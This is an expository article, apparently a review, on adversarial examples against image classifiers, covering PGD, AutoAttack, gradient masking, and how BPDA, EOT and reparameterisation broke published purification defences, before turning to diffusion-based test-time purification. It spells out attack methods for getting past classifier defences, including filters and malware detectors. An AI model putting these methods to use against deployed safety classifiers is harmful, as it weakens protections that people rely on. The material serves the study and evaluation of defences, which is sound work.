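# Input purification, gradient masking and test-time optimisation as defences against adaptive attackers

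## Adversarial examples, purification and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker adjusts the colour values of a photograph of a horse by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier (a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list) labels it a ship. Attackers have used the same method on malware detectors, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions voice assistants and filters for indecent images among the likely targets. It also explains why adversarial examples matter even when no attacker is expected. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst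 case may find it immediately.

Many of the defences researchers have proposed use purification, in which the defender alters each input before classification to remove whatever an attacker may have added. Purifiers have often scored well in their developers' own tests and badly in later ones, so most of the debate about them is about how to measure robustness.

### The attacker's problem

Write f for the classifier, x for the original image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. Whether f gets x + δ wrong is a yes-or-no matter and gives an attacker no direction to search in. Attackers therefore work with a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier puts less probability on the correct class; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,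 treat the attack as a maximisation:

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under a stated norm. The changed image must also be a valid image.

Most of the literature uses one of two norms. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

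Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, enough to move one number by half its range or all 3,072 by a little over 2 steps each. An ℓ∞ attacker who uses the full 8 steps everywhere makes a change of ℓ2 length about 1.7. Scores are therefore comparable only when the norm and budget are both the same.

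Real attackers do not keep to such limits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend testing within them as a minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss. One step, under the ℓ∞ norm, is

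xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The attacker first computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which measures how fast the loss would change if each of the 3,072 numbers went up slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each number. This suits the ℓ∞ norm, which gives every number the same limit, and changing one number less does not let another change more. The attacker then moves every number by the step size α in its direction. Finally, the projection Π moves any number outside its permitted band back to the nearest edge. With α at 2 steps, the red value of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stay at 108 for as long as the gradient points upwards.

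Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven such steps from a random starting point and tested it with twenty. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better than PGD. This is reasonable for networks like theirs, whose gradients carry useful information, but much less so for a defence that disturbs the gradients.

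PGD also depends on a well-chosen step size, which people testing their own defences often get wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD, which halves the step size whenever progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. The paper's AutoAttack suite runs APGD with two different losses, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and an attack that uses no gradients. It counts the defence as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds.

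### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly when nobody attacks. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed one means either that no working perturbation exists or that the search was too weak to find it. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true figure but never lower, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*.

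Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true risk and the risk measured with that attack. Testing on more images reduces the sampling error in an estimate of clean accuracy, but it doesn't reduce obscurity, which shrinks only when the model is tested with a better attack.

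For a single CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the upper bound on robust accuracy fell as the attack got stronger. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

In a more extreme case, Croce and Hein tested a published defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under APGD with their alternative loss. They found the cause of a similar, smaller discrepancy in another model. The network was so confident that the probability of the correct class rounded to 1 and nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero, so PGD had no useful gradient to follow. Dividing the network's raw output scores by a constant changes none of its decisions, but it restored the gradients and sharply lowered the measured robustness. This is gradient masking, in which the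 gradients become useless but the adversarial examples still exist. Across 49 non-random models, AutoAttack gave lower robustness than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes a small five-layer network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. The trade-off is a clean accuracy of 44.73%, which few people would accept in a working system.

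### Where a defence can act

Some defences act entirely during training. In adversarial training, the most important of them, the trainer attacks each training image with PGD and teaches the network to classify the attacked version correctly. Formally, the trainer picks the network parameters θ that minimise the attacker's maximum, averaged over the data:

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

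Adversarial training produces a static model, a classifier that performs the same computation on every input. It takes no extra computation to run. However, each training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

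Other defences leave the network unchanged and apply a fixed transformation to the input, such as compressing every image or averaging the predictions over several cropped copies. In the slides that accompany their evaluation, Croce and colleagues separate these from defences that run an iterative optimisation for each input, altering either the input or the model before it predicts. Purifiers fall into both groups, because a purifier can either smooth every image in the same way or search, for each image, for a nearby one that looks clean by some criterion. Croce and colleagues examined nine test-time optimisation defences and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an input as the underlying static model.

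### Attacking a purifier

A system with a purifier P in front of the classifier computes f(P(x)). The attacker's problem becomes

max L(f(P(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The budget applies to the image the attacker submits. P may then change that image by far more than ε, in any way the defender chooses. To run PGD on this problem, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole composition. By the chain rule, this is the transposed matrix of derivatives of P multiplied by the gradient of the loss at the purified image. A plain classifier has no such matrix. For a purifier that rounds values, draws random numbers or runs for hundreds of iterations, the matrix may be undefined, noisy or very demanding to compute, and much of the later dispute is about how well an attacker can compute or approximate it.

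In a white-box attack, the attacker knows P, f and all their parameters, but not future random draws. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The defender can therefore keep fresh randomness for each input secret, but not a single random vector that it adds to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtraction.

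In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ on one model and uses it against another. Against a purifier, this usually means attacking f alone and then feeding the result to f(P(x)), which avoids differentiating P. Papers on purification defences have often relied on such tests, but they are weak evidence, because P may remove a perturbation tuned to f alone and still let through another of the same size. Transfer attacks can overstate even a static model's robustness. The network that kept 45.8% accuracy under direct PGD kept 64.2% when Mądry and colleagues computed the attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when they used a copy trained without adversarial examples.

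An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence and targets the whole system. If P has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the real P in the forward pass and substitute a differentiable approximation when computing gradients (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). If P is random, the attacker can average gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Uesato and colleagues instead attacked PixelDefend, an early purifier built on a generative model, by estimating gradients from the system's outputs alone. Their attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 10%, compared with 75% in a reproduction of the original evaluation.

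White-box access does not by itself make an attack adaptive. An evaluator who has every parameter of a defence can run AutoAttack at its default settings and still learn very little about the defence's robustness, because AutoAttack was designed and tuned for static models.

### The score to beat

In April 2026, an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues from 2024 ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%, compared with 94.78% and 0.0% for an ordinary network on the same list. The record seems to have stood since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the network first, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024.

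The runner-up's AutoAttack score was also only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to the leading network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but APGD combined with BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

How much higher scores could go is uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, and the trends they fitted across many smaller models level off near 90%. In a small study, they found that people were also about 90% accurate on attacked images, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end processors. If a defence reported much more than 90% at this perturbation budget, a weak attack would be a more likely explanation than better-than-human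 accuracy.

This list excludes most purifiers. Croce and colleagues note that RobustBench's rules exclude randomised models, models whose input gradients are zero and models that optimise during inference, because a standard attack cannot test them reliably. The 73.71% therefore comes from a common procedure, while a purifier's figure usually comes from an attack that its own authors chose.

Adversarial training still has well-known drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists poor scaling to large models, little protection against types of attack not used in training, and a persistent loss of clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about how to improve on it. Sceptics such as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), who broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, expect a purifier's high score to fall once someone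 designs an attack for that defence. Supporters of test-time optimisation argue that spending computation on each input as it arrives can provide robustness that no static model can. Advocates of provable guarantees trust a score only when a proof covers every perturbation within the budget, and they use randomness to obtain such a proof.

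## The case that attackers who know the defence will defeat it

Sceptics point out that a classifier with a purifier in front of it is still a function from images to labels, which an attacker can treat like any other. One defence examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) is a simple blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. With the blur in place, the network correctly classified 80% of the adversarial examples that had been computed without it. But image classifiers already consist largely of layers that take weighted averages over small blocks, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as one more such layer and attacked the longer network, F(blur(x)). On average, they needed perturbations no larger than for the network without the blur.

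Sceptics expect more elaborate purifiers to fail for the same reason. Any useful classifier gives different labels to different images, so it has a boundary where its label changes. In an ordinary network the boundary runs very close to natural photographs, which is why tiny perturbations work. A purifier moves the boundary, but it also has to leave clean images mostly unchanged to preserve accuracy on them. Sceptics therefore expect the boundary to stay close enough for an attacker to cross.

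The defender also has to settle on a system first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as necessary. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does. They add that a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one.

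### A purifier that removes only the gradient

A classifier with two input coordinates is enough to show how a purifier can stop PGD without making the system any more robust. The classifier outputs A if x₁ − x₂ is positive and B if it is negative. The purifier rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The input is (0.6, 0.4), the correct output is A, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.12.

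The attacker needs to lower x₁ and raise x₂, but PGD cannot find that direction. Rounding turns 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 all into 0.6, so a tiny change in the input does not change the output. The gradient through the purifier is therefore zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. An evaluator who stopped here would count the input as robustly classified.

Now suppose the attacker still rounds the input to get the system's answer, but computes the gradient as though rounding did nothing. This gives the gradient of the bare classifier, which points the right way. With steps of 0.04, the attacker goes to (0.56, 0.44) and then to (0.52, 0.48), both of which still round to (0.6, 0.4). The third step brings the total shift to 0.12 and reaches (0.48, 0.52), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6), so the answer becomes B.

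The purifier removes the gradient but doesn't move the nearest error. Without the purifier, the answer changes to B once both coordinates have moved by just over 0.1, past the point (0.5, 0.5). With the purifier, x₁ has to fall below 0.5 and x₂ has to rise above it, which also takes just over 0.1.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient, and an answer to each

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from how a defence is built, rather than masking that a network develops during training. They distinguish shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients. The same three kinds appear in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

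Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, as in the rounding example. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) regarded such gradients as an advantage. They tested five transformations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first three were cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and quantisation of each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. The fourth, total variance minimisation, discards about half the pixels at random and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the rest. The fifth, quilting, rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches of clean photographs, chosen from a store of a million, so that none of the attacker's pixels remain.

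Guo and colleagues argued that total variation minimisation and image quilting were strong defences because they were random and non-differentiable, which would hinder even an attacker who knew about them. But the attacker in their main tests knew only the network, not the transformation, so these were transfer attacks. Under these attacks, accuracy was 40–60% with averaging over 30 random crops and 30–40% with minimisation or quilting, compared with 76% on clean images.

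BPDA is the answer to shattered gradients. If the purifier's output is close to its input, the obvious stand-in is the identity, as in the rounding example:

∇ₓ f(P(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point P(x)

The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and uses it to update the unpurified image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the approximation is good enough over many iterations. The real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. They used BPDA against JPEG compression and quantisation, EOT against random cropping, and both against minimisation and quilting. At the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest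 of the five. The attack was also targeted, with the wrong class chosen in advance, and it succeeded every time.

The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. The thermometer encoding defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers wrote a special attack that searched over these codes, and reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt step with a gradual ramp in the backward pass, and the two figures fell to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone would have done better than 30%, because the encoded network had trained against the weaker attack and had learned to resist only that one.

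Defences that make random choices for each input produce stochastic gradients. One such defence resizes every image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 331 pixels at a random position, giving over 12,000 combinations of size and position. An attacker who computes the gradient for one combination learns little about the next. The developers tried an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible".

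EOT makes the broader attack practical, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random transformation and t₁ to tₙ are n draws of it. The attacker makes fresh draws at every step, so the perturbation cannot overfit to any one set of draws, and the attacker does not have to go through all 12,000 combinations. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%.

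Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a purifier runs a long chain of computations. By the chain rule, the gradient through the chain is the product of the derivatives at each stage. Over 100 stages, a factor of 0.9 per stage shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 increases it almost 14,000-fold.

PixelDefend uses a generative model of image probability to adjust the input pixel by pixel, approximating the most probable image within ε of it. Its developers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, and thought it impractical to differentiate through the whole process. BPDA avoids doing so by treating the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass, and it lowered the accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues also lowered it to under 10%, using an attack without gradients. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially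 trained classifier did not improve the classifier's robust accuracy.

For purifiers that run an optimisation loop, Athalye and colleagues proposed reparameterisation, which means searching over a different set of variables. Their example was Defense-GAN, which relies on a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. Given an input, Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to look for the z whose picture G(z) is closest, and passes that picture to the classifier. A perfect version would leave any picture that G can produce unchanged. The attacker can therefore search among those pictures directly:

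minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)) over z

The first term keeps the picture close to the original x, the second falls as the classifier's answer becomes more wrong, and the constant c balances them. The gradient now passes through G only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The search worked every time, with perturbations about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

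However, reparameterisation defeats only a perfect Defense-GAN, which nobody has built. The real one searches imprecisely and often changes the attacker's picture slightly, so that the classifier gets it right. Athalye and colleagues had to return to BPDA, which lowered the defence's accuracy only to 55%. Reparameterisation still showed that the generator G can produce pictures that are close to a real digit and fool the classifier, so a more accurate search would have made the defence weaker.

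### The results for ICLR 2018

These defences all come from one year of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. According to the slides of a talk by Athalye and colleagues, thirteen defence papers appeared there, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

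| Defence | Gradients | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Random pruning of the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
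| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST digits, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. The ℓ2 budgets are averages per pixel, so they are not comparable with the ℓ2 length of 0.5 commonly used on CIFAR-10. The third entry measures how an input's nearest neighbours are spread around it. Its developers proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. Where adversarial training was an optional addition to a defence, the figure is for the defence without it.

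The two defences that survived are both forms of adversarial training, which does not purify inputs and leaves the classifier's gradients usable. Ordinary attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network therefore worked some of the time, about as often as its developers had reported. Cascade adversarial training is a variant that trains one network on attacked images generated on another. It survived largely because its developers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy, at a budget where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below either claimed figure, but this is better evidence that the original tests were honest than that the two methods give much protection.

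### Warning signs

An evaluator can often spot gradient masking from results that should be impossible if the attacks work properly. Athalye and colleagues list five such results, and the rounding example shows all but the first.

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
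- A transfer attack, or one that only queries the system, does better than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the other attacker knows and more. In the rounding example, an attack on the bare classifier arrives at (0.48, 0.52) and fools the whole system, while PGD on the whole system gets nowhere. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had the same symptom, with 67% accuracy under a transfer attack and 80% under its developers' white-box attack.
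- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Such an attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class. Defense-GAN's developers ran an unlimited attack, and it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Within the budget of 0.12 around (0.6, 0.4), about one random point in 144 gets the answer B, so a thousand guesses should turn up about seven. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000.
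- A larger budget does not help the attacker. The larger region contains the smaller one, so success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. PGD stays at (0.6, 0.4) whatever the budget is.

Developers sometimes misread evidence that their own defence masks gradients. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke combined several networks through an error-correcting code and kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, which leaves any classifier guessing. The developers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Their implementation took exponentials and then logarithms of the same quantities, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations, changed the loss, and reduced accuracy from 57% to under 5% at a budget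 of 0.031.

Passing these checks does not show that a defence is robust. Another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied used adversarially trained detectors. They expected it to survive because its design was simple and its developers seemed to have done everything right. The one fault was in the loss function of the attack the developers had used to test it, which rose when every detector's score went up equally, even though this did not change the predicted class. With a better loss, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%.

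### The same pattern in 2017 and 2020

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study covered ten defences from seven papers, most of them detectors, which reject suspicious images instead of cleaning them. An attacker can still combine the classifier and detector into one function. For a typical detector on a ten-class problem, the study treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and ran a standard attack towards one of the other ten. Five of the defences gave no extra robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker didn't know about them and used a stronger standard attack. One detector caught 99% of the examples from two weak attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

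The study also undermined the idea that adversarial examples share some property that a defence can detect. One detector relied on statistical components that adversarial digits used far more than natural ones did. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of the images. In MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the borders contain ordinary image content.

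The most resistant of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and flagged any image whose label kept changing. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of their examples. They then averaged the loss over many fixed random draws, much as EOT does with gradients, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took perturbations about five times as large as before, though still too small to see. They called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and described randomisation as the most promising direction for future work.

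According to Tramèr and colleagues, developers had tried an adaptive attack on almost none of the new defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team still lowered the reported robustness of all thirteen defences they chose, using existing techniques. The teams behind twelve of the defences replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

Several of the thirteen defences altered the input. One compressed each image to its main frequencies and rebuilt it, to protect against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Its developers had tested it only with transfer attacks. The compression had usable derivatives, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an ordinary attack on f(P(x)). The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

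Mixup inference is a defence that blends the input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs over the blends. It raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 42.5% to about 57% under its developers' own adaptive attack. That attack computed several adversarial examples separately and averaged them. Averaging weak perturbations does not produce a strong one, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the blends at each step of the attack. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, 1.4 points above the network's accuracy without the defence.

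ME-Net, which discards random pixels and fills them in again, was a harder case because its developers had already tested it against BPDA. But they had not averaged gradients over the randomness within each step. Averaging 40 gradients per step cut accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained version. With adversarial training alone, the same network keeps over 40%. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training worse by weakening the attack used in training.

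The most direct test of the sceptics' view was a defence that masked gradients deliberately. Each layer kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so the network's output changed abruptly with the slightest change to the image, and local gradients were useless to an attacker. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to recover the overall direction, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

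Some defences failed after simple changes to the attack's settings. For one ensemble of networks, tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running it for 250 iterations instead of 10 brought accuracy down to 10%. Because the faults were so varied, Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-designed attack succeeded completely. Croce and colleagues' 2022 study of nine test-time optimisation defences later added to this record of failed defences.

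### How far the argument goes

The three studies make a strong case that a failed gradient attack is not evidence of robustness. They also justify low expectations of any new purifier that only its developers have attacked. But they do not show that every purifier must fail. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the techniques they broke have no merit, only that a defence needs a strong adaptive test before anyone should believe in it.

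The rounding example has the same limitation. Rounding left the nearest error where it was because it used no information about which inputs are legitimate, and a different purifier could do better. Suppose that every genuine input is either (0.8, 0.2), for which the correct answer is A, or (0.2, 0.8), for which it is B, and that the classifier is badly calibrated and answers A only if x₁ − x₂ is more than 0.4. Without a purifier, an attacker can change the answer for (0.8, 0.2) by moving each coordinate by 0.1. If a purifier first replaces any input with the nearer of the two genuine ones, the attacker has to move each coordinate by more than 0.3. This purifier has zero gradients almost everywhere, just as rounding does, but it triples the perturbation the attacker needs. Zero gradients therefore don't show whether a defence is robust, and an evaluator has to find out where the errors are.

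PixelDefend and Defense-GAN attempted this better kind of purifier, using a generative model instead of the list of genuine inputs. They failed at least partly because the models were not good enough. Defense-GAN's generator could produce digits that were close to real ones but that the classifier got wrong, and a purifier that treats the generator's output as genuine would leave them unchanged. A better generative model might produce fewer such images, but whether it would produce few enough has to be tested, because results for the models of 2018 cannot settle it.

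A few defences also kept some robustness that the attackers could not remove. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's purifier and attacked the classifier alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10% at a budget of 8/255, although it had no adversarial training. Training on damaged and repaired images seems to have made the classifier itself slightly more robust, even without the purifier.

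Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating BPDA as a general method for functions without derivatives, since it works only when a smooth stand-in behaves much like the original function. The identity function is a reasonable stand-in for JPEG compression but a poor one for a purifier that redraws much of the image. If an attack with a poor stand-in fails, the defender learns as little as from a failed PGD attack on a rounding purifier. Diffusion models, which later replaced the older generators in purification, also redraw much of the image, and researchers disagreed about whether anyone had computed their gradients correctly.

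## The case for optimising each input at test time

Diffusion models describe natural images much better than the generative models used in PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Supporters of test-time optimisation argue that a defence can use a diffusion model to estimate what each input looked like before any attack, and that this gives robustness a static model cannot have.

Supporters of test-time optimisation argue that a static model has to use one set of parameters for every input and every kind of attack. Adversarial training, for example, gives little protection against kinds of attack not used in training. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) measured this on CIFAR-10. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 70.90% accuracy under them at a budget of 8/255, but only 2.93% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their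 values. A network trained by the same method against ℓ2 attacks had 84.77% accuracy under them at a budget of 0.5 and 53.32% under the ℓ∞ attack. The developer has to retrain the network to close such a gap.

A purifier does not change the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a little random noise to the image to obscure the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Neither step depends on the classifier or the attack, so the same purifier can in principle protect a classifier already in use against unforeseen attacks. The diffusion model has to be trained only once, on clean images.

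DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that the best amount differs from image to image, and that cleaner images need less. Any fixed setting will therefore be too strong for some images and too weak for others, which is the simplest argument for adapting to each input.

Supporters also argue that knowing about the defence does not help the attacker much. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) describes a purifier that changes each image to lower its contrastive loss, a label-free measure of how consistently a network represents altered copies of the same picture. Attackers who ignore the defence produce images with a high contrastive loss, and the purifier can undo the attack by lowering it. Attackers who take the defence into account must fool the classifier while keeping the loss low. The paper calls this a "lose-lose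 situation" because keeping the loss low makes the classifier harder to fool.

That argument holds only if few images within the budget meet both aims. The extra condition rules out some perturbations, but an attacker needs only one of those that remain. Croce and colleagues attacked this defence and found it slightly less robust than the static model it was protecting. They still considered test-time optimisation promising, partly because a defence that can change an input almost arbitrarily has more options than a fixed one. Similar methods had also helped classifiers cope with naturally degraded images.

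### Changing the input or changing the model

Croce and colleagues divide these defences into two kinds. Input purification uses optimisation to change the image, then passes the result to the unchanged classifier. Model adaptation leaves the image as it is and changes the network's parameters, its activations or the running statistics it uses to rescale them. Of the nine defences they studied, seven purified the input and two adapted the model.

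One of the two model-adaptation defences is based on the assumption that a perturbation distorts the network's activations more with every layer. It compares the activations at each layer with a simplified reconstruction of them, then uses gradient descent to find small offsets that reduce the difference. The other defence passes the image's features through a layer defined by a differential equation. The equation is designed to settle at stable points, so that a small change in the starting point should die away.

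The purifiers differ mainly in what they optimise. Some use a hand-written criterion, and others use a generative model or a self-supervised loss, such as the contrastive loss. Five of the nine defences used gradient descent, with one to 40 steps, and seven needed a second network besides the classifier.

Score-Opt, likelihood maximisation, AAOpt and TARO, the main diffusion-based optimisers since 2023, all purify the input.

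### Estimating the original image

Let x′ be the image the system receives and x the unknown original. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate original given the received image is

p(x | x′) ∝ p(x′ | x) · p(x)

The factor p(x) is the prior, the density of clean images. It is high for pictures that look like ordinary photographs and low for photographs with a strange pattern on top. The factor p(x′ | x) describes how the original x might have turned into the received image x′. The most probable original maximises the product of the two factors, or equivalently minimises the sum of their negative logarithms.

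The defender doesn't know how the attacker works and needs some assumption about p(x′ | x). The simplest is that the attacker's change resembles Gaussian noise with variance s² in each value. Then −log p(x′ | x) equals ‖x − x′‖² / 2s² plus a constant. Multiplying everything by 2s² gives the purifier's problem:

minimise ‖x − x′‖² + λ · (−log p(x)) over x, with λ = 2s²

The first term, the fidelity term, keeps the answer close to the received image. The second pulls the answer towards images that are likely under the prior. If λ is zero, the purifier returns the received image with the perturbation still in it. If λ is very large, the purifier returns the most typical image it can find, regardless of the original. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) uses a general version of this objective in which the fidelity term can be any differentiable measure of how well x explains x′.

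### How a denoiser supplies the gradient

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but gradient descent requires only the gradient of log p(x), called the score, which a diffusion model approximates.

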